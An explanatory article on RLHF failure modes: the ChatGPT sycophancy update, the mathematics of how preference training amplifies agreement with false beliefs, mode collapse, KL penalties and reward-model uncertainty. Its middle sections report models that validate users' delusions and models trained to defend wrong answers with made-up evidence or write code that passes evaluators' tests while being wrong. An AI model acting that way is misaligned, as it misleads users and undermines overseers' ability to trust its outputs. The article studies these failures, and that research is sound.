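Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests that gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the A/B measurements included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of data that the update had added to the reward, so those clicks couldn't show that the reward was flawed.

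Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations required for launch measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' doubts against the positive numbers and launched the update, which it later said was the wrong decision.

Four employees told The New York Times that test users preferred one candidate version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reprinted in Khaleej Times. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, the team responsible for the model's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management went ahead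 for the sake of engagement. These later reports conflict with OpenAI's account on whether anyone had named the problem before launch, but in both, experts had doubts and OpenAI gave more weight to user metrics.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase and fuller release notes. For training, it said it would revise how it collects feedback and weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

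### How a small tilt grows

OpenAI's accounts do not explain why a modest preference for agreeable answers produced such a visible change. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) offer a mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They study agreement with a false belief that the user states or implies in the prompt, which is a narrower behaviour than flattery. Each response either agrees with the belief or corrects it.

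The best policy under a KL penalty of strength β multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(reward/β). Let p be the probability that the reference policy agrees, m₁ the average of exp(reward/β) over its agreeing responses, and m₀ the same average over its correcting ones. After training, the probability of agreement is p × m₁/Z, where Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀. Subtracting p gives

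change in agreement = p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

So training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. (Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the quantity here.) The condition for best-of-N sampling is similar, but a response's rank raised to the power N − 1 replaces the exponential.

In the simplest case, all agreeing responses have one reward and all correcting responses have another. If raters choose agreement 55% of the time, their odds are 55 to 45, and the Bradley-Terry reward gap is log(55/45), or 0.2. Training multiplies the policy's odds of agreeing by exp(0.2/β), which is the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy's odds shift by just as much as the raters' odds differ from even. At β = 0.1, the raters' odds are multiplied together ten times. For a reference policy that agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, the trained policy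 agrees this often:

| β | Raters choose agreement 51% of the time | 55% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 34% | 39% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 49% | 68% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 76% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 49% | 96% | 99.9% |

Hard optimisation can make a model that rarely agrees with false beliefs do so much more often, although the factor p × (1 − p) suggests that such a model has little to amplify, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a confident model largely escapes the effect. With a 55% tilt, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time reaches 7% at β = 0.1 and 36% at β = 0.05.

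When β is large, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, so the condition becomes a comparison of average rewards. Shapira and colleagues trace this comparison back to the raters' preferences. For each pair of an agreeing and a correcting response, they consider the log odds that raters prefer the agreeing one. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters and the comparisons are unlimited, agreeing responses get the higher average reward exactly when the average of these log odds across all pairs is positive.

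Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a negative average gap. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other tenth are so grovelling that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average gap, in log odds, is −0.09, so very light optimisation (β above about 10) would reduce agreement. At β = 1, m₁ is already 1.35 times m₀, because training can shift probability from the grovelling responses to the pleasant ones. The average gap is easy to measure, but once optimisation is strong, its sign can wrongly predict whether agreement will rise or fall.

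### Evidence from open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken guess, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to correct the error. They then scored the responses with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and the larger reward models did no better.

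The reward models favoured correction on the other 60 to 70% of prompts, so they had not learned a general rule that agreement is good. The instructions also affected style, and the supportive responses may have sounded warmer or more assertive. The team did not control for length or sentiment, so part of the gap may be unrelated to agreement.

The team then applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model. A larger N produced more sycophantic answers on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and fewer on the rest. This direction is expected, since the same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, but the result shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses carries over to another's. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than its supervised starting point, though this compares only one pair of models.

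None of these experiments measured raters' choices. The paper relies on its theory to link those choices to the reward, and on an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

### More feedback of the same kind

In the theory, sycophancy increases even with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that fits them perfectly, because the labels themselves favour the wrong response. This differs from over-optimisation caused by a reward model's mistakes on unfamiliar text, which fresh labels can correct.

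Collecting more comparisons makes the reward model more confident in this error without correcting it. If raters choose the response that agrees with the user 55% of the time, 100 comparisons leave the observed share about one standard error from an even split, which could easily be chance. After 10,000 comparisons, it is about ten standard errors away. The reward model then has little epistemic uncertainty, and it is right about what raters choose but confidently wrong about what is good for the user. An ensemble trained on these labels would share the error, so agreement among its members would not be evidence against it.

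A different kind of feedback could help. Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. The second cause should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, so Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using independent labellers would produce less sycophantic models, though they have not tested this. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts, so if the conjecture is right, maximising those ratings is risky. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction would also change what the feedback measures, but a user may remain satisfied with a false belief for a long time.

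### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that leaves the raters alone. Among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the reference policy does, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum. The answer is to run the usual training after subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

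λ = max{0, β × log(m₁/m₀)}

The penalty multiplies the weight of agreeing responses by exp(−λ/β), which lowers m₁ to m₀ and restores the original odds of agreement. In the example with a 55% tilt, λ is 0.2, equal to the reward gap the raters created. The relative odds among agreeing responses, and among correcting ones, are the same as under ordinary training. Calculating a separate λ for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the paper also derives a single penalty that limits agreement on average.

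The correction only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so a reference policy that agreed with false beliefs 30% of the time would still do so after training. The developer also needs a program that detects explicit and implicit agreement, and must know which beliefs are false. Since training would maximise a reward that includes the detector's output, the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes too. Shapira and colleagues do not test the penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

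### Wrong answers that convince evaluators

Labels can also favour a wrong response because raters miss the error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes this more likely. They used two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model using PPO against two reward models, a general one trained on chat preferences and a task-specific one trained on human judgements of such arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, to imitate how people check code.

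Thirty-five evaluators then judged answers, with the passage in front of them and three minutes per answer. Ten students judged programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which, and each task had 250 questions. The false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

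| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Actual correctness barely improved. After training, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The programming model wrote tangled code that often passed every test an evaluator tried. When the team rewarded true correctness instead, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

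Wen and colleagues presented this as the result of a standard RLHF procedure. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) disputes that. In the published code, the training program kept only the opening of each passage, and GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could score only how plausible an argument sounded, and the policy could not learn to answer correctly.

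They repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, used a newer language model and asked for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They also tested the newer model and prompts with the policy's passages cut again and hidden from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward model's score rose, so the newer model or the new prompts must explain part of the difference.

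In a response printed with Chandna and colleagues' post, the original team said it hid the passage deliberately, to simulate judges who have no time to check a long text, and noted that truncation is common in RLHF software. That is a defensible way to study weak supervision, but the paper did not mention it, and it makes the question-answering result poor evidence about ordinary RLHF. The programming result is more reliable. The training program cut off about a third of the problem descriptions in that experiment, but even Chandna and colleagues doubt that this explains most of the effect. They did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how persuasive the repaired model's remaining wrong answers would be.

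## Loss of variety after preference training

RLHF can do damage even when the labels are sound and the reward model fits them exactly, because it makes the model's answers more alike. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a model trained with DPO for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close relative. Both stories they print are about a Dr Amelia who looks after her father.

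Mode collapse occurs when a policy concentrates on a few kinds of response even though others are equally good. A model that stops making mistakes also gives less varied answers, but this is not collapse. Collapse is harmful in creative writing, on contested questions where the model may give only the majority opinion, and on hard problems where a developer samples many attempts and needs just one to succeed. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, credit an early measurement to Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), who found that RLHF reduced variety both among answers to the same prompt and between answers to different prompts.

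### A two-to-one preference

Xu and colleagues studied the problem with one prompt and two possible responses, each a single token. The pretrained model produced the first token with probability 0.77 and the second with 0.23. The simulated population preferred the first token two thirds of the time and the second one third, so pretraining had underestimated the second token's popularity. They then trained the model using REINFORCE with KL penalties of several strengths.

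The second token's probability fell towards zero under a weak penalty. A strong penalty prevented this only by keeping the model at its pretrained probabilities. No penalty strength raised the second token's probability to one third.

The closed-form optimum has the same limit. A two-to-one preference corresponds to a Bradley-Terry reward gap of log 2, so the optimal policy's odds of the second token against the first are (0.23/0.77) × (1/2)^(1/β). That gives the second token a probability of 13% at β = 1 and 0.03% at β = 0.1. A larger β raises the probability towards the pretrained model's 23%, but not above it. If the pretrained model had been evenly split, β = 1 would have given one third, so a KL penalty can match the preference by chance. But a developer sets one β for all prompts, and Slocum and colleagues put the usual range at 0.01 to 0.1.

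### Agglomerative and inclusive models

Xu and colleagues call a model agglomerative if it can put all its probability on the response that most people prefer. An inclusive model produces each response in proportion to how many people prefer it.

Maximising average reward leads to an agglomerative model, because a bandit problem always has an optimal policy that pulls a single arm. Head-to-head tests also favour this kind of model. Suppose two thirds of people prefer one token and a third prefer another. One model always writes the more popular token, and a second model writes each token in proportion to how many people prefer it. The models differ on a third of prompts, and the first model wins two thirds of those comparisons. It therefore wins 22% of all comparisons, loses 11% and ties the rest, although the second model represents people better.

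The team's alternative is Inclusive Learning from Human Feedback (ILHF). It has no separate reward model and uses log π(y | x) as the reward. Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted probability that a person chooses y over y′ is then π(y | x) / (π(y | x) + π(y′ | x)), and the loss is

loss = −log(π(y⁺ | x) / (π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x)))

Let q be the model's probability of writing the second token. Over pairs that contain both tokens, the average loss is −(1/3) log q − (2/3) log(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 1/3. A pair with the same token twice gives a loss of log 2 whatever q is, so it doesn't affect which q is best. In the experiment, ILHF recovered the one-third share.

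This loss is the same as DPO's with β = 1 and no reference policy. Without the reference policy, the model can reach the right shares, but nothing keeps it near sensible text. DPO can already move probability to responses that nobody compared, and ILHF is no better protected against that. Xu and colleagues also tested longer sequences, where ILHF again approached the target distribution and every REINFORCE run moved away from it. But the vocabulary still had only two tokens, and the simulated raters followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

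Matching the split of preferences in the population is also not always the right target. It can suit differences in taste, such as when a third of readers prefer a formal tone and the model writes formally a third of the time. But if a third of the labels on an arithmetic question are mistakes, a model that matches the split in the labels will get the sum wrong a third of the time.

### Sharpening a majority

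Suppose 60% of people prefer one of two responses that the reference policy writes equally often. The raters' odds are 1.5 to 1. At β = 0.1, the best policy raises those odds to the tenth power, as in the sycophancy example, and 1.5¹⁰ is about 58. The trained model writes the majority's choice 98% of the time. Slocum and colleagues state the general rule for two responses, where p is the share of people who prefer y:

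π★(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × p^(1/β)

They also imagine a survey question on reducing income inequality, with four answers favoured by 55%, 20%, 15% and 10% of people. If each answer has a fixed reward and the reference policy gives all four equal probability, the best policy at β = 0.1 gives the first answer 99.996% of the probability.

Small preferences have less effect at moderate values of β. If 52% of people prefer one of two synonyms, a model trained at β = 0.1 produces that word 69% of the time, which reduces variety but doesn't eliminate it. At β = 0.01, the model produces the word 99.97% of the time.

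The KL-regularised optimum gives some probability to every response the reference policy can write, but that probability can be tiny. In the 60% example at β = 0.01, the minority's response appears about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ samples. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that these probabilities are never zero, but that is not enough to support its conclusion that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse.

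Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes it to maximising average reward, which the penalty counteracts. The second account is more accurate about the cause, since without any penalty the best policy would always write the majority's choice. But Slocum and colleagues identify a real defect in the penalty. A single coefficient, β, controls both how varied the policy is and how closely it follows the reference, so a developer can't change one without the other.

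### Forward and reverse KL

The usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called reverse KL and averages over the trained policy's own responses. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), averages over the reference policy's responses, so it heavily penalises a policy that stops producing something the reference often wrote. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering, which suggests that switching to forward KL would be a simple remedy for collapse.

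In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that this intuition does not carry over well to reinforcement learning. The textbook descriptions assume a model fitted to a given target distribution, whereas in RLHF the penalty is measured against the reference policy and helps determine the target. They show that under common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, both directions of KL tend to give a target concentrated on few responses, so a perfect optimiser would collapse the policy.

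The formulas for the two optima make the claim easy to check. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the optimum under forward KL as

π(y | x) = β × π₀(y | x) / (c − r(x, y))

where the constant c, larger than every reward, makes the probabilities add up to 1. If two responses have equal rewards, their denominators are equal, so their odds are the same as under the reference policy. Reverse KL also leaves those odds unchanged. Suppose a model solves a problem by one valid method nine times as often as by another, and a program gives both a reward of 1. Neither penalty moves the target towards an even split.

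With unequal rewards, both directions concentrate the policy as β shrinks, but at very different speeds. In the example where 60% of people prefer one response, the other has these probabilities:

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 11% |
| 0.01 | about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.2% |

As β shrinks, the probability of the less popular response falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. GX-Chen and colleagues are therefore right that changing the direction of the KL does not remove the tendency to collapse, but it can still determine whether anyone ever sees the minority's response.

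*EMA Policy Gradient* also shows that the forward KL optimum for one reward function equals the reverse KL optimum for a transformed reward. At β = 0.1 in the example, forward KL has the same effect as roughly halving the reward gap under reverse KL. This is consistent with MARA, the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, which changes the target distribution so that it has several modes. Two equally good responses become equally likely under reverse KL only if the reward includes a term −β log π₀(y | x), which cancels the reference policy's effect on their relative probability.

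Experiments have found larger differences between the two directions than this analysis might suggest. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to write SQL database queries, and a program checked the results. They report that reverse KL led to a single style of solution, while forward KL led to several. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly in a single attempt and in at least one of 16 attempts. The BIRD questions resemble the training data, while Spider uses other databases. The last column averages six mathematics tests, with 8 to 64 attempts per problem.

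| Training | BIRD, 1 attempt | BIRD, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 60.4 |
| No KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 52.4 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 48.5 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 61.0 |

The two penalties did about equally well on the task the model trained for. Forward KL did better on other tasks, where it preserved abilities that the other methods damaged. However, the forward KL method also differed in applying its penalty only to prompts that the starting model usually solved, using stored correct answers. Minimising forward KL on stored answers amounts to ordinary imitation of them, so the experiment mainly supports rehearsing old skills during training.

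Other results on the direction of the KL penalty are mixed. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better for mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept more randomness than the task needed. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) favours forward KL, but measures it against a distribution derived from the current policy instead of the original model. Lambert describes an account by Chen and colleagues in which models trained with reverse KL forget less, because training can move probability towards a new skill without disturbing an old one. The size of the penalty, the prompts it covers and its reference distribution seem to matter at least as much as its direction.

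### Raters' taste for familiar text

Neither penalty explains why a policy would narrow among equally good responses, since both keep the relative odds of those responses the same as in the reference policy. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that one cause is raters' systematic preference for familiar text, which is consistent with established findings in cognitive psychology, and they report evidence for it in preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result as a tendency for raters to choose the response to which a base model assigns higher probability, even when the responses are equally correct. As with sycophancy, collecting more comparisons does not remove this bias.

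A slight taste for the familiar can have a large effect. Suppose it adds 0.1 × log π₀(y | x) to each response's reward. A response ten times as probable as an equally good rival then wins 56% of comparisons. In the optimum, the reference probability now counts twice, once through the penalty and once through the reward:

π★(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + 0.1/β)

At β = 0.1, the exponent is 2, so reference odds of 3 to 2 become 9 to 4. At β = 0.01, the exponent is 11, so the same odds become about 86 to 1.

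Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no training. The user asks the model for several possible responses and a probability for each. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares this with asking for all the answers the model can give. On simple questions with many valid answers and a limit of 100 per question, also asking for probabilities raised the share of answers found from 92.4% to 93.8% with Llama 8B but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt did worse than the plain request with both models. Asking for a list may therefore provide most of the benefit, though this test did not compare these prompts with sampling one answer at a time.

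### Where training loses variety

Preference training is only one stage of a modern model's development, and it may not be the stage that loses most variety. Karouzos and colleagues measured 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model family whose developers released a version after every stage. All had 7 billion parameters. One was the base model, and the other 12 came from it by one of three routes:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning with checked answers.
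- **Instruct** started from Think's supervised version, trained on about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources, and then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

The team generated 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested questions. Their main measure of variety represents each response as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and averages the distance between pairs. For Think, it counts only the final answers and leaves out the reasoning. The changes below are percentages of the base model's variety:

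| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | −62 | −38 |
| DPO | −4 | −23 |
| Reinforcement learning | +4 | −5 |
| Variety left | 38 | 34 |

RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety. Most of Think's loss of variety therefore came before preference training, when it imitated only two teachers. Instruct's supervised stage restored some of the lost variety, but DPO then reduced it again.

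Because Instruct began from an already narrowed model, the table can't separate the effect of broader data from that of retraining. The team also sampled every model at temperature 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, although the base model's developers recommend 1.0. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, supervised training can leave a model with either too little or too much variety, depending on the model and the dataset.

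Variety fell more in meaning than in wording. On story prompts, Think's score for varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred Think's and Instruct's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety on these prompts but won only about half of its comparisons.

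Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on correct answers alone to find how much of the narrowing came from dropping wrong answers. On a test of instruction-following, 83% of the loss remained, compared with 57 to 64% on mathematics, and 38% and less than 10% on two coding tests. So most of the variety lost on the coding tests consisted of errors, but on the other tasks the models had also stopped giving some good answers.

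Low variety also makes repeated sampling less useful. On school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers improved the base model's accuracy by 24 points and Think's by 0.4. Think was already right 93% of the time, which left little room to improve, so a comparison at equal accuracy is more informative. On an algebra test, an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning switched off both scored about 49%, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Taking the most common answer improved the RL-Zero model's score by 15 points and Think's by 7.

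Switching off Think's written reasoning lowered accuracy but did not restore variety. This supports the conclusion that the format of written reasoning is not the cause of the loss. Karouzos and colleagues conclude more broadly that no change at the time of use can fix the problem alone, but they did not test prompts that ask for several answers at once.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues' remedy changes the training objective so that variety has its own setting. The KL penalty is the difference between two quantities:

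KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y | x) over the policy's responses, and it is larger when the policy spreads its probability more widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is the average of −log π₀(y | x) over the same responses, and it is larger when the policy writes text that the reference policy finds improbable. Standard RLHF multiplies both by β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL) gives the entropy a separate weight α and maximises

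average of r(x, y) + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π₀)

Writing the three terms as one average gives r(x, y) + β log π₀(y | x) − α log π(y | x). This is an ordinary reward with a bonus for entropy, and the same steps that gave the RLHF optimum now give

π★(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α)

With α = β, this is standard RLHF. A larger α flattens the policy. In the example with a 60% majority and β = 0.1, the policy produces the majority's choice 98% of the time at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2, 69% at α = 0.5 and 60% at α = 1. In Xu and colleagues' two-token problem, α = 1 and β = 0.1 would give the rarer token a probability of 31%, close to its one-third share. The remaining gap comes from the reference policy and disappears at β = 0.

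As with DPO, the developer can train on comparisons directly:

loss = −log σ(α log(π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x)) − β log(π₀(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)))

Setting α = β gives the DPO loss, and setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the ILHF loss. SPL therefore covers both methods and the losses between them.

SPL's optimum is the DPO optimum with each response's probability raised to the power β/α and then rescaled. Slocum and colleagues call α/β a global temperature, by analogy with the ordinary sampling temperature. Raising the ordinary temperature flattens the distribution over each next token, which quickly produces nonsense because one strange token can spoil the rest of a response. A global temperature preserves the ranking of whole responses by probability. That alone does not guarantee better text, since the two temperatures would be identical for responses of a fixed length with independent tokens. SPL's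 advantage may come partly from training on pairs of real responses.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on conversations and paired each of three measures of quality with each of three measures of variety. SPL gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairs. In six of them, it beat every sampling method the team tried, including methods that cut off improbable tokens.

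They also trained a model for general chat and reasoning and sampled 128 attempts at each of 400 problems, 200 from each of two mathematics datasets. A problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On the hardest school-level problems, SPL beat standard DPO by 10% at 128 samples and needed 84 samples to match DPO's result at 128. This measure assumes a checker that always recognises a correct answer. A reward model that sometimes chose wrong answers would capture less of the gain.

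SPL did worse than standard DPO on easy and medium problems, where one attempt is usually enough, and higher global temperatures lowered the success rate of a single attempt. Quality also fell as α rose, though the text seldom became nonsense. The best results came well below α = 1, the value at which the policy gives each response its share of the population's preferences. Slocum and colleagues suggest that noisy labels may explain this. Raters disagreed on 37% of pairs in the conversation dataset, and much of that disagreement may be random error. Favouring the majority corrects such errors, while a higher α preserves them along with genuine differences of opinion. The developer has to choose α without knowing how much of the disagreement is genuine.

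### Comparisons from a collapsed policy

Lost variety also makes human labels less informative in the next round of online RLHF. Suppose a policy gives one of two responses to a prompt, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Two samples from it will differ 48% of the time. If training sharpens the probabilities to 98.3% and 1.7%, two samples will differ only 3.4% of the time. Collecting 100 comparisons between the two responses would then take about 3,000 labeled pairs instead of about 210.

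Real responses are rarely identical, but comparing two that differ only in phrasing gives the reward model little information about responses with different content. The story results from Olmo 3 show that wording can stay varied while meaning narrows. Raters comparing such responses would be judging style, and if they prefer familiar phrasing, their labels would add to the bias that helped narrow the policy.

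A policy that has lost variety is also hard to correct. REINFORCE can directly raise the probability of a response only after sampling it, so it almost never does this for a response whose probability is close to zero. Xu and colleagues point out that gradient-based training cannot later correct a fully collapsed distribution, even if people's preferences change. DPO has a related problem when both responses in a pair are near the same mode. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the gradients are small in this case, which would explain why DPO changed Think so little.

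The reward model's errors can persist too. If it scores a response too low in an early round, the policy avoids that response, and the score stays wrong because nobody sees the response again.

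## Estimating what a reward model does not know

A reward model scores any response, whether it was trained on thousands of similar comparisons or none. An uncertainty estimate predicts how large the error in that score is likely to be. Developers could use it to discount high scores that rest on little evidence, or to decide which responses people should compare next. Both uses require the estimate to be large where the reward model is wrong, which has proved difficult to achieve for language models.

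### Missing data and divided opinion

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer one response to another because it has learned that people are evenly split, or because it has learned nothing about the pair. The first case is aleatoric uncertainty, which is variation in the labels themselves and remains however many comparisons people make. The second is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data and shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

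Training several reward models and comparing their predictions is one way to separate the two. Suppose three reward models score the same two responses. The logistic function turns each reward gap into a probability that a person prefers the first response:

| Reward gaps | Predicted probabilities | Average | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, 1.8, 2.2 | 0.88, 0.86, 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.0003 | 0.106 |
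| −1, 0, 1 | 0.27, 0.50, 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.036 | 0.214 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The variances come from a standard formula, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, applies to preferences. Let the label be 1 if the person chooses the first response and 0 otherwise, and let p be the probability that one of the models predicts. Then

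variance of the label = variance of p across the models + average of p × (1 − p)

The first term is epistemic and the second is aleatoric.

With gaps of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.2, the models all predict that most people prefer the first response. With gaps of −1, 0 and 1, their predictions differ on which response is better, so more comparisons would help. With three gaps of 0, they all predict that people are evenly split, and further comparisons would add almost no information. The average prediction is 0.50 in both of the last two cases, so a single reward model's prediction could not distinguish them. Even when the models' predictions differ, most of the variance is aleatoric, because human choices are noisy under the Bradley-Terry model unless the reward gap is large.

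The noise in preference labels can be considerable. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) simulated raters with a large reward model fitted to human comparisons. Two simulated raters gave the same label only about 62% of the time. That is the rate expected if about three quarters of raters preferred the same response in every pair.

The variance of the raw scores would be misleading here. Suppose one model scores two responses 6 and 5, and another scores them −4 and −5. The models make the same prediction because both score the first response 1 point higher, yet their scores for each response differ by 10. *RewardUQ* therefore trains its ensembles with a penalty that keeps each pair's scores centred on zero.

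### Choosing questions in control tasks

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this kind of disagreement to choose which questions to ask people. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from comparisons between video clips one to two seconds long. Each of three reward predictors learned from a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement from the comparisons and is the same size as the original dataset. Such a sample repeats some comparisons and omits about 37% of them, so the predictors tend to differ where there is little data.

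The program drew ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see. Each predictor estimated the probability that a person would prefer the first clip, and the program showed people the pairs for which these estimates varied most between predictors.

To measure the benefit of choosing pairs by disagreement, Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Choosing by disagreement helped on some tasks, but on others they found that "it actually impairs performance". Gleave and Irving (2022) wrote in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* that performance improved on about three quarters of the tasks. The curves in the original paper average only three to five runs, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation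 and would have preferred to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in the label.

If all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward predictors learned only part of the task. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score.

Contractors labeled each comparison in these tasks in three to five seconds, and 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computation. Text takes longer to judge. Gleave and Irving estimate that 100,000 comparisons of summaries, at five minutes each, would take more than four years of full-time work, so choosing questions well would save much more labor than in these tasks.

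### Ensembles of language reward models

Gleave and Irving tested whether the approach also works for language models. Each member of their ensemble was a copy of a 417-million-parameter version of Gopher, a DeepMind language model, with its own randomly initialised last layer. They trained each whole network on human comparisons of summaries. For each member, every comparison had an equal chance of being counted twice or left out, which is a simple form of the bootstrap.

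The comparisons came from an existing set of 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, with the human labels hidden. At each step, the program drew 16 pairs at random, chose one and revealed its label, until it had 4,096 labels. The team compared four ways of choosing:

- a random pair
- the pair with a predicted probability closest to 50%
- the pair on which the ensemble's probabilities varied most
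- Thompson sampling, which here meant picking a random member of the ensemble and taking the pair to which it gave the highest reward.

Over five runs, no method of choosing pairs produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice, whether the test summaries came from Reddit posts or news articles. Choosing pairs with predicted probabilities near 50% may fail because it favours pairs on which people are split. Choosing pairs by the ensemble's variance should avoid this problem, but it did no better.

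The uncertainty estimates could have been poor, the rule for selecting pairs could have been a bad way to use them, or all the pairs could have been about equally informative. To check the estimates, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth. They sampled new labels from those probabilities and trained ensembles on part of the data. They measured the error on each pair as the KL divergence between the true probability and the ensemble's prediction.

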